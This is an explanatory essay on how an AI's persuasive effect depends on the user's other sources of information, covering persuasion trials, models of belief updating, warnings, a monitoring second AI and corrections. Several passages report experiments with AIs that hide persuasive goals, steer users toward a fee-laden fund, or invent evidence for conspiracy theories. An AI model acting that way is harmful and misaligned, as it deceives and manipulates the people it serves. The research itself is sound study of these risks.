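# How an AI's persuasive power depends on the user's other sources of information

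## How AI persuasion is tested and what the tests leave out

AI persuasion is the use of text or speech from an AI system to change what people believe or do. Researchers mostly study it by paying volunteers to chat with a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that argues for some position. They then compare the volunteers' opinions with those of people who had a different chat or none. In these experiments, current models shift opinion further than champion debaters. But the volunteers also have friends, newspapers and search engines to learn from before and after the chat. The same model might persuade people more if they had few other sources of information or nobody around to disagree with it, and the usual experiment doesn't test this.

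Imagine two users, Nadia and Owen, who have the same conversation with the same AI one afternoon. The AI argues for abolishing inheritance tax, and each user's agreement rises from 40 to 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. That evening, Nadia brings up the argument at dinner with friends. One friend thinks it's nonsense and explains why, and another half agrees with it. Owen talks to nobody for the rest of the month, and when he has doubts, he takes them back to the AI.

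An experiment that ends when the conversation ends gives Nadia and Owen identical scores, even though their views may differ a month later. Owen may have kept more of the change, since nobody argued against it. But Nadia's friends could have sided with the AI and pushed her past 53, and Owen could have forgotten the conversation within days.

### Terms

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" to mean any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. This includes manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The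 wider sense fits the experiments better, because a rating on a scale measures how far a belief moved but not how the change came about.

A person's other sources are everything besides the AI from which they learn about an issue, such as people, news, search or a second chatbot. A counter-voice is a person, message or system that disputes what the persuader says, like Nadia's sceptical friend. Her other friend, who half agrees, is one of her other sources but hardly a counter-voice. An experiment could therefore vary whether a person has company independently of whether they hear disagreement.

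Owen is socially isolated, but he may not be lonely. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes loneliness as a painful feeling that comes from a gap between the contact people want and the contact they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections, which an outsider could count. A person who sees many people can therefore be lonely and still hear plenty of disagreement. WHO estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide. It also estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents, though those figures are based on more limited data.

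Isolation also doesn't determine how many sources a person has. A recluse may read five newspapers, while a sociable person may have heard about an obscure policy only from a chatbot. The relevant measure is source concentration, the share of a person's information on an issue that comes from a single source. A precedent in media economics is *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019), which used survey answers from more than 72,000 people in 36 countries to calculate the "attention share" of news organisations. An outlet scores 1 for a person who follows only that outlet, 1/2 for a person who follows it and one other, and 1/3 for a person who follows it and two others. Its attention share is the average score across the population.

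Kennedy and Prat's example shows how attention share differs from audience size. A country's voters fall into three equal groups. The first follows only one television channel, the second follows a different channel and a newspaper, and the third follows a different newspaper and two websites. Each of the six outlets reaches a third of the voters, but the first group's channel has an attention share of 1/3, while each of the second group's outlets has 1/6 and each of the third group's has 1/9. Kennedy and Prat weight every outlet a person follows equally because their survey did not record how long people spent with each. The survey also asked only about news outlets, so it left out friends and family. If the same crude count included friends and chatbots, the AI would score 1 for Owen on inheritance tax, and 1/3 for Nadia if she heard about it from the AI and two friends.

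### A standard trial, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiments' procedure is close to the field's standard one, except that the human persuaders were unusually strong.

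Each participant, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and paid about £12 an hour, first rates a British policy proposal on three items scored from 0 to 100. The average is the participant's starting belief. Software then randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants are not told whether their partner is a human or a machine. The two sides take turns typing for two to ten turns; the persuasive conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. The participant then rates the proposal again.

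People who got the neutral chat form the control group. They do everything the other participants do except go through the persuasion, because a second rating can differ from the first for other reasons, such as boredom or a better reading of the question. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between people assigned to persuasion and people assigned to the control. If the persuasion group finishes at 60 on average and an otherwise similar control group at 47, the effect is 13 points. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in age and politics and also in how many friends they have and how much news they read.

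The measured effect of AI persuasion always depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so they measured what a chat adds to one-sided reading. More often, the control group has a neutral chat or watches an unrelated video. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared people who had persuasive conversations with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, in experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, studied 19,145 people, showed the control group a video, and asked for opinions immediately after the chat.

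In the first experiment of the 2026 contest, AI moved people by roughly 13 points. The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results for each kind of human persuader on policy questions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
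| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The team let them pick the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers did.

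The AI did no better than the coached debaters only when the team limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. Across all the conditions, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

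How far these results apply outside the experiments is debatable. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beat the experts in single sessions but calls the set-ups contrived and rates AI's overall persuasive ability somewhat below the median professional's. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found an effect about a tenth as large when a chatbot covertly included its arguments during everyday use.

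### What happened to the effect afterwards, and who was easier to move

In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations with both measurements, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the earlier *Levers* experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. The models and samples differ, so the two results can't be combined to estimate how quickly the effect fades, but in both cases most of it disappeared.

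People forget arguments. They also hear opposing views, read the news and drift back into agreement with those around them. If forgetting caused most of the 11-point drop, Owen's belief should fade about as fast as Nadia's, but if other people caused most of it, his should last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary what participants heard during those months, so the drop fits either explanation.

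Another result is more relevant to the question. The team tested whether any of 14 participant characteristics changed the size of AI's lead over human persuaders, and two did. The lead was larger among people who agreed less at the start, perhaps because they could move further toward agreement. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among people who knew more.

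People's knowledge comes partly from their past sources, so we would expect this pattern if other sources make an AI's arguments less persuasive, but it is weak evidence that they do. The figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders, which could be larger among less informed people because the humans did worse with them, even if AI did no better. Participants also were not assigned to know more or less. Those who knew little about planning law, for example, may also have cared little about it, which alone could make them easier to persuade.

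### What the design fixes without saying so

Participants in these experiments heard only the AI's side for 14 minutes. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, produced each reply in less than a second, and made 37 claims per conversation, or two or three a minute. A participant with a search engine open would struggle to check many of them. Some studies explicitly rule out other sources. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) told participants not to consult external resources and listed this among its limitations. More often, other sources are missing simply because the format doesn't include them.

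The debaters were not rivals in this sense either, because each participant heard only the AI or only a debater in a given conversation. AI's 4.6-point lead comes from comparing these separate conversations, and it does not predict what a listener would believe after hearing the AI argue one side and a debater the other. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, as Nadia knows and trusts her friends.

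The trial therefore leaves out a contested setting, in which another source can answer the AI, but it doesn't measure an isolated one either. Participants bring years of earlier reading and conversation, and some will have an objection ready before the AI finishes its first message. They all reached the study through the internet, so each had some access to other sources, whether or not they used it. They return to those sources when the session ends. Nobody in the trial spends a month, as Owen does, with only the AI to consult when a doubt comes up.

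Random assignment spreads people with many and few other sources of information evenly across the groups in a persuasion trial. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but the result is still an average that can hide differences between those people. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten participants have plenty of other sources and move 12 points, while the tenth has almost none, arrives with fewer objections, and moves 22. The average effect would be 13 points, which is correct for the sample but far too low for the tenth participant. To find the difference, researchers would have to measure people's other sources and compare effects across them or, better, randomly assign people to have more or fewer sources.

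The missing sources may matter most for accuracy. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of its claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. If people cannot catch a false claim during the conversation, any correction has to come later, from another source such as a knowledgeable friend or a news report. When a trial takes its second rating of belief within minutes, no participant has had a chance to receive such a correction.

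A related gap, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how often, or for whom, AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Nadia may have chatted with the AI instead of listening to an hour of radio news that had its own slant on inheritance tax. Owen might otherwise have heard nothing about the tax, in which case his 13 points would be all that anyone had told him.

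## Models of a listener with one source or several

Whether Owen's isolation makes the AI more persuasive depends on how people combine what they hear from different sources. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this, which differ on how much a second source would change. The simplest one treats a belief as a weighted average.

### A weighted average

A listener begins with a belief, the prior, and then hears one or more sources, each of which claims some value. The final belief is:

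final belief = (prior weight × prior + sum of source weight × source claim) / sum of all weights

The weights represent how much the listener trusts each source and her own prior. Statisticians set a source's weight to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a source whose errors are typically half as large as another's gets four times the weight. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weighted average equals the estimate from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence.

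Suppose the prior and every source have equal weight, and the listener starts at 50 on abolishing inheritance tax. An AI that claims 80 moves her to 65 if she hears it alone. The table shows what happens when she also hears one other source. Net change is how far her final belief is from 50. The AI's contribution is her final belief with the AI minus her final belief without it, keeping the other source's claim the same. The isolation difference is the AI's contribution when it is the only source (15 points here) minus its contribution when she also hears the other source.

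| Other source | Belief without the AI | Belief with the AI | Net change | AI's contribution | Isolation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 65 | 15 | 15 | n/a |
| Neutral, claims 50 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ally, claims 80 | 65 | 70 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Opponent, claims 20 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Extreme opponent, claims 0 | 25 | 43 | −7 | 18 | −3 |

With the opponent at 20, the listener would end at 35 without the AI. The AI raises her belief by 15 points, as much as it would if she heard nobody else, so she ends where she began. Comparing her belief before and after would therefore miss the AI's effect.

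This happens because the AI's contribution equals its share of the total weight multiplied by the distance between its claim and the belief she would otherwise hold. Any other source cuts the AI's share from a half to a third. An opponent at 20 also moves the belief she would hold without the AI, so that it is 45 points from the AI's claim instead of 30. The AI's contribution is 15 points either way, because a third of 45 equals half of 30. The two effects cancel when the opponent has the same weight as the AI and is equally far from the prior on the other side. A milder opponent reduces the AI's contribution, and a more extreme one increases it.

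An evaluator therefore has to choose between net change and the AI's contribution, because the two measures can differ on whether isolation increases the AI's influence. Removing the opponent raises that influence from 0 to 15 when it is measured as net change, but makes no difference when it is measured as the AI's contribution. Net change is the better measure if the concern is what people end up believing, such as how many users finish with a false belief about a medicine. An opponent who brings them back to 50 has prevented some harm, whatever the AI contributed. The AI's contribution is the better measure of what the AI itself does, and a randomised trial estimates it, provided that the control group meets the same other sources.

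A strong prior reduces the effect of isolation. If the listener's prior has four times the weight of any source, the AI moves her 6 points when it is her only source and 5 when a neutral source is present, so the effect of isolation shrinks from 5 points to 1. A trial that removes someone's other sources for an afternoon leaves in place the prior they have built up over years, so it could find little effect even if a long period of isolation had a large effect.

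With fixed weights, the model predicts that isolating the user increases the AI's contribution when the missing sources would have been neutral or would have agreed with the AI. The model would be wrong if a trusted neutral source left that contribution unchanged, or if an opposing source with the same weight as the AI, and equally far from the prior, cut it sharply.

### Copied claims, discounts and growing trust

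Some sources copy others. Suppose Nadia's friend agrees with the AI because she asked the same AI the day before. If Nadia doesn't know this, she counts two independent claims of 80 and moves to 70, when the evidence supports only 65. If we hold the friend's claim fixed, the AI adds 5 points, as in the ally's row of the table. But the friend would have had nothing to say without the AI, so its full effect on Nadia is 20 points. Owen can make the same mistake with the AI as his only source. If he asks it five times and treats each answer as fresh evidence, he ends at 75.

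A listener may also discount a source that she knows to be one-sided. If Nadia learns that somebody instructed the AI to argue for abolition, she might give it half the usual weight, which would move her to 60 instead of 65. Often another source reveals the slant. Suppose the opponent at 20 also tells her about the instruction. She would end at 44 with the AI and at 35 without it, so the AI moves her 9 points, compared with 15 for a listener who hears only the AI and suspects nothing. The isolation difference is therefore 6 points when the opponent also damages the AI's credibility, up from zero when the opponent only made a counterclaim.

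Trust can also grow if nothing ever contradicts the source. Suppose that after a month of conversations without an objection, Owen gives the AI twice the weight he gave it at first. A new claim of 80 would then take him from 50 to 70. Nadia's sceptical friend keeps her from giving the AI more weight, so its contribution to her belief stays at 15 points, compared with 20 for Owen. Owen would be making an error, because the absence of objections is evidence of reliability only if somebody was in a position to object, and nobody was. Testing whether people make this error would require a trial with more than one conversation.

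Beliefs in real conversations also follow a different path from the one averaging implies. If a listener averaged in repeated claims of 80, their belief would rise towards 80 in ever smaller steps and never move back. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. The listeners fell into two groups of similar size. One group moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and the other by about 44. The second group shifted a lot early on, then drifted partway back.

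Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener in which each disputed claim depends on three or four supporting beliefs, and each argument slightly shifts some of those beliefs. A language model that scored transcripts for human-likeness gave this listener 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for a language model that simply role-played a listener. The AI is the only persuader in both the experiment and the simulation, so neither tests how a sceptical friend would affect the way the listener's beliefs change.

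### Zaller: receiving, accepting and sampling

In the weighted average, the listener receives every message and gives it some weight. The political scientist John Zaller dropped that assumption in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which introduced the receive-accept-sample model. A person first has to receive a message, which is more likely if it is intense (loud and frequent) and the person follows politics. The person then accepts or rejects it. When asked for an opinion, the person averages the accepted considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

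The acceptance step is the most relevant to isolation. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) explains that people in Zaller's theory reject messages that conflict with their values, but only if they notice the conflict. To notice it, they need "cueing messages", which connect an argument to a value or a political side. A friend who remarks "that's the policy your party has always fought" gives a cue, even if she offers no argument about inheritance tax.

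Suppose Owen and Nadia each hold two considerations for abolition and two against, and both have values that would incline them to keep the tax. The AI offers two new arguments for abolition. Owen doesn't notice that they conflict with his values and accepts both, so four of his six considerations favour abolition and he moves from 50 to 67. Nadia's friend gives her one consideration against abolition and a cue that leads her to reject one of the AI's arguments. She ends at 50, but would have been at 40 without the AI. The AI therefore adds 17 points for Owen and 10 for Nadia. If Nadia had accepted both arguments, it would have added 17 for her too, so the cue accounts for the whole difference.

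The sampling step could explain why the effects of AI persuasion fade. When people rate their belief minutes after the chat, they draw heavily on what the AI has just said. Months later, they draw on whatever is easiest to recall. Nadia's friends may have given her new considerations by then. Owen has no new ones, but his old ones come back to mind, so his belief could drift back even though nobody has argued with him.

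People in a trial are certain to receive the message, but in ordinary life they may not. Guess and Coppock (2020) note that in Zaller's model, people with little political awareness are among the least likely to be swayed. In a trial, they should be among the easiest to move, because they receive the message and have few cues with which to resist it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly criticize AI persuasion research for mostly measuring acceptance and ignoring how hard it is to get people to listen. Including the cost of recruiting an audience, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, though campaigns found the traditional methods much easier to scale up. Recruitment costs would not apply to people who already use a chatbot regularly.

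The model predicts that isolated listeners, who lack cues, will accept more arguments that conflict with their values. It doesn't predict an increase for arguments that fit their values, since a cue would give them no reason to reject those. The prediction would fail if researchers gave some listeners a clear cue from a source they trust and those listeners accepted just as many value-conflicting arguments as listeners without the cue.

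The evidence for the acceptance step is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception was roughly as Zaller would expect, with 65% of the most aware third knowing where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion on the agreement to their values.

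Free trade dominated that campaign, so cues may have reached almost everybody, whereas a private chat with an AI includes no such cues. This defence of the model is plausible, but Dobrzynska and Blais warn that it is too easy to make. The model's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, and nobody has defined those terms exactly, so a supporter can explain away most results after the fact.

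In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years later, Zaller (2012) maintains that the core model is sound but concedes that his book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Partisans often repeat their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. A trial that records only ratings on a scale could overstate an AI's influence in the same way.

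A rival theory puts less emphasis on awareness. Enns argues in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* that the proportion of opposing messages among those a person receives is what matters. If so, the fact that everything Owen hears about politics comes from one side would matter far more than how little he hears.

### Prat: influence limited by attention

In *Media Power* (2015), the economist Andrea Prat models how much harm a biased news organisation could do in the worst case. Its owner cares only about getting the worse of two candidates elected, and publishes only the reports that favour that candidate. Honest outlets publish all the reports they have, most of which favour the better candidate. Voters don't notice the owner's omissions. They remember some number of reports, drawn at random from the sources they follow, and vote for the candidate that most of those reports favour.

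The same reasoning applies to inheritance tax. Suppose four in five honest reports favour keeping the tax, and the AI passes on only those that favour abolition. Owen hears nothing else, so he always supports abolition. Nadia also hears from two friends who report honestly, so a third of what she hears comes from the AI. If she remembers a single report, the chance that it favours abolition is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5), or 47%. With an honest AI, the chance would be 20% for both of them, so the slant adds 27 percentage points for people like Nadia and 80 for people like Owen.

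Those figures compare a slanted AI with an honest one. The AI's contribution compares having the AI with having no AI, which changes Owen's figure. Uninformed voters in Prat's model choose at random, so without the AI Owen would support abolition half the time, and the AI's contribution to his vote is 50 points. Nadia's friends alone would leave her at 20%, so the AI's contribution to her vote is still 27 points. The isolation difference is 50 minus 27, or 23 points.

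If Nadia instead remembers everything, 47% of what she has heard favours abolition, which is less than half, so she always supports keeping the tax. With only one honest friend, the figure would be 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5), or 60%, and she would always support abolition. In this example, a trusting listener with a perfect memory gets no protection from one honest friend but complete protection from two, so the number of other sources may matter as much as whether there are any.

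Prat measures a media organisation's power by the largest vote lead it could overturn in an electorate where each voter remembers one report. If the organisation's share of all attention is a, that lead is a/(1 − a). An organisation with a tenth of all attention could overturn a lead of 11 percentage points, and one with half could decide any election. Kennedy and Prat apply the formula to the imaginary country described earlier, where six outlets each reach a third of the voters. The channel that is its viewers' only source could overturn a lead of 50 points (75–25), while an outlet whose audience also follows two others could overturn a lead of only 12.5 points.

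These numbers apply only if every voter takes the news at face value. If only a share v does, Kennedy and Prat replace a with v × a in the formula. The sole-source channel can then overturn a 10-point lead if at least 27% of voters are naive, while the outlet that shares its audience with two others needs at least 73%. If voters fully understand the owner's motives, they disregard the biased outlets and the owner has no power. Prat notes one exception, an owner who controls every source.

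On isolation, the model predicts the maximum proportion of people a slanted AI could win over, which rises with the AI's share of their attention. In the example, the AI could win over at most 47% of people like Nadia, however much or little they remember, and all the people like Owen. A trial in which it won over 60% of people like Nadia would refute the model, but one that found only small effects would not, because the model sets only a maximum. The model is therefore better suited to showing which users could be at risk than to forecasting how far their opinions will move.

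A fair test would also need a better measure of attention than a count of sources. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute chat may take up far more of a person's attention than a friend who makes one remark over dinner. Prat suggests weighting sources by the time a person spends on each, rather than equally, where researchers have the data.

### Gentzkow and Kamenica: when rivals inform the listener

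Prat's worst case assumes gullible listeners. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study listeners who can't be fooled this way. Each persuader, or "sender", chooses what evidence to gather, and the listener sees both how the sender gathered it and what it showed. Senders can't fake a result, but they can choose a test that suits their purpose.

A listener might give a 30% chance to the claim that abolishing the tax would raise growth, and be willing to sign a petition for abolition if that chance reaches 50%. The AI commissions a study designed so that it always supports a true claim and supports a false one three times in seven. Out of 100 such claims, the study would support all 30 true ones and 30 of the 70 false ones. Half of the supported claims are therefore true, so a favourable study raises the listener's belief to exactly 50% and she signs. The AI gets 60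 signatures out of 100, compared with none without a study, although only 30 of the claims are true.

Her average belief is still the 30% she started with, because it is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. A trial that measured only average belief would show no effect, while one that counted signatures would show a large one. In actual trials, average beliefs do shift, which suggests that participants are not this sophisticated. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the AI argued against whichever side the participant started on, and it moved people more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Listeners who fully allowed for the arguments being one-sided should not, on average, move toward whichever side the AI takes.

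Suppose there is also an opponent who wants her not to sign. After a favourable study she would sign, so the opponent gains by commissioning a further, conclusive test, which will stop her half the time. She now signs in 30 cases, all of them correctly. Without the AI, the opponent would have had no reason to commission a test, because she wasn't going to sign. The AI therefore adds 60 signatures per 100 claims when it is the only source and 30 when it faces an opponent, so the isolation difference is 30.

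The general argument relies on the fact that a sender can add to what the others have revealed but can't take any of it away. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider three ways to increase competition: stopping senders from colluding, adding more senders, and making their aims conflict more. None of these makes the possible outcomes less informative overall. If some of the senders want exactly opposite things and care enough about shifting the listener's belief, the senders together reveal the whole truth.

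Competition doesn't help the listener when the senders have the same goal, as two chatbots with the same instructions would. A second source that is also meant to get her signature has no reason to expose the first study, so she may be no better informed than she was with the AI alone.

The opponent also needs to be able to answer. The result assumes that gathering evidence takes no money or effort and that every sender can run any test, including tests that build on another sender's results. In the published version of the paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that without such assumptions the effect of competition is ambiguous and depends on which signals each sender has available. Nadia's friend may want to refute a claim about growth but have no way to check it over dinner.

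More competition can hurt the listener even when every test is available. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a form of coordination failure in which rivals reveal different facts from those they would have revealed together, rather than more facts. The listener is worse off if the facts they leave out mattered more to her decision than the ones they add.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic result. Wu and Ye's experiment *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), which shares its title with Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper, compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single sender chose a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the receiver followed the sender's suggestions. The two competing senders revealed more information in total. The participants were told the game's rules and payoffs, though, whereas a chatbot's user usually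 has to guess the chatbot's objective.

The model predicts that isolated people will make worse decisions, not that their average belief will shift. People who never hear from someone able to argue well against the AI should be worse at telling true claims from false ones, while people who lose only like-minded company should be no worse at it. The prediction would be wrong if people who heard both the AI and an equally well-equipped opponent were no better at this than people who heard only the AI.

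The models' predictions differ most clearly when the AI faces an equally strong opponent. In a model with fixed weights, the AI's contribution is the same with or without the opponent. The contribution falls if the opponent supplies a cue, as in Zaller's model, or exposes the AI's slant, and it halves in the petition example. To find out which model is right, researchers need some participants who hear only the opponent. Otherwise, they cannot calculate what the AI contributed when both sides spoke.

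## What an opposing argument or a dissenting companion does to persuasion

When Nadia's sceptical friend disputes the AI's case for abolishing inheritance tax, she gives Nadia an argument to weigh against the AI's. The friend also shows that a sensible person can disagree with the AI, which may help Nadia resist the AI's persuasion even if she forgets the argument. Owen could get the same argument from a web page or a second chatbot, but he would find it harder to replace a companion who disagrees with the AI.

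Researchers have mostly studied opposing arguments and dissenting companions in separate experiments. In the experiments on arguments, people encounter the opposing case, or a warning about the persuader, before, during or after the attempt to persuade them. The dissenter in the classic experiments on companions usually gives no reasons for disagreeing.

### Before: inoculation and warnings

In the early 1960s, William McGuire and his colleagues studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These beliefs were surprisingly easy to weaken, and McGuire thought this was because people had never needed to defend them. He gave some participants a weak attack on a belief along with a refutation of it, and they later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments for the belief. He called this inoculation, by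 analogy with vaccines. It also gave some protection against arguments the participants had not seen before.

On McGuire's account, an AI could easily shake any view of Owen's that nobody has ever disputed. But whatever the AI taught him would be just as untested, and the first competent opponent he met might talk him out of it. The AI could prevent this by raising weak objections and answering them, which would inoculate Owen against his friends' arguments. Peter Suedfeld tried a similar two-sided message on people confined alone.

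A warning can also reduce persuasion, even though it gives the listener no counterargument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. GPT-4.1 then argued with participants about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued with them about one of 15 political topics in another. Across 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the shift in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37 to 60). Adding which side the AI would take to the general warning had no detectable additional effect.

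The absolute reductions were small, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, where the evidence for an effect was also weaker. The 48% figure could still understate the protection. The AI argued against anyone who started with a clear opinion, and people who give high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when they answer again. Some of the shift in the unwarned group was therefore probably not persuasion, and if so, the warnings removed more than 48% of the AI's effect.

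Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction with a more specific disclosure. In their study, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to hide its persuasive goal. The 60 issues were chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in the *Levers* experiments. People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI moved 13.1, which is not a meaningful difference. The shift was 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

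At least 98% of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI, so the label probably failed because it added nothing new. The instructions explained the AI's motive. People who had read them reported arguing back more, which suggests that they came up with some of the missing counterarguments themselves. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about this only after measuring opinion, so they can't show that arguing back caused the reduction.

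Both experiments support the idea that listeners discount a source they know to be one-sided, and the discount is larger than the earlier example assumed. In a weighted average where the AI and the listener's prior start with equal weight, halving the AI's effect means cutting its weight to a third of its original value.

This is encouraging for isolated users, because Owen can see a notice on a screen as easily as Nadia can. But someone who knows the AI's instructions has to be willing to reveal them, and an operator who wants to manipulate people won't be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suspect that a disclosure would have less effect as people got used to it. Their participants saw it in one conversation, whereas Owen might see the same notice every day for a month.

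### During: opposing messages and a second adviser

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond to opposing arguments presented together. They gave people frames, which are descriptions of an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. One issue was whether an extremist group had the right to hold a rally, which a frame could present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A strong frame moved opinion when people saw it alone, but two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out.

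When opposing frames cancel out, people's views change less overall, but that doesn't show that either frame lost influence. As in the model with fixed weights, an equally strong opponent can bring people back to where they started even though the persuader contributes as much as it would alone.

Chong and Druckman's frames were fixed texts, but in a live conversation an opposing voice can respond to what the AI has just said. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private notes when it detected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

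The second AI reduced how often users made the choice promoted by the manipulative adviser, from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, where it could have been due to chance. When the adviser was honest, the second AI lowered the share of users making the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points, partly because it mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering.

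Some users would have picked the expensive fund without any encouragement, but the experiment can't show how many because everyone in it had an AI adviser. The results therefore show how much the second AI changed people's decisions, but not what share of the first AI's influence it removed. They also show that the opposing view can come from an AI instead of a person, and Owen could run one on the same laptop.

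### After: corrections

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether people give up a false belief that an AI has just encouraged. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An AI then argued for or against the theory. The median conversation lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment.

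In the first experiment, the team used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief started at about 55. It rose 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell 12.1 points when the AI argued against it.

As a correction, everyone who had heard the AI promote a theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had a second conversation with a fresh copy of standard GPT-4o. This copy had the whole transcript, including the first AI's instructions, and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used standard GPT-4o throughout, belief rose 11.9 points and fell 15.4 after the correction.

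The correction combined counterarguments with the news that the AI had deceived the participant. A rough estimate suggests that the counterarguments alone could account for most of the fall in belief, and perhaps all of it. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory lowered belief by about 22% of its starting level of 55. A 22% fall from the higher level that belief reached after promotion would be 15 points, and the observed fall was 19. In the second experiment, if belief also started near 55, the same calculation predicts a fall of 16 points, and the observed fall was 15.

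People also weren't just following whoever spoke last. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard an argument against a theory then had a conversation that corrected any false claims in that argument, and they kept most of their new scepticism.

These are close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, everybody received it, and the corrector knew exactly what the first AI had said. Nadia's friend would have to work from Nadia's memory of the conversation. Costello and colleagues also measured belief right after the correction, so they couldn't tell whether the false belief later returned.

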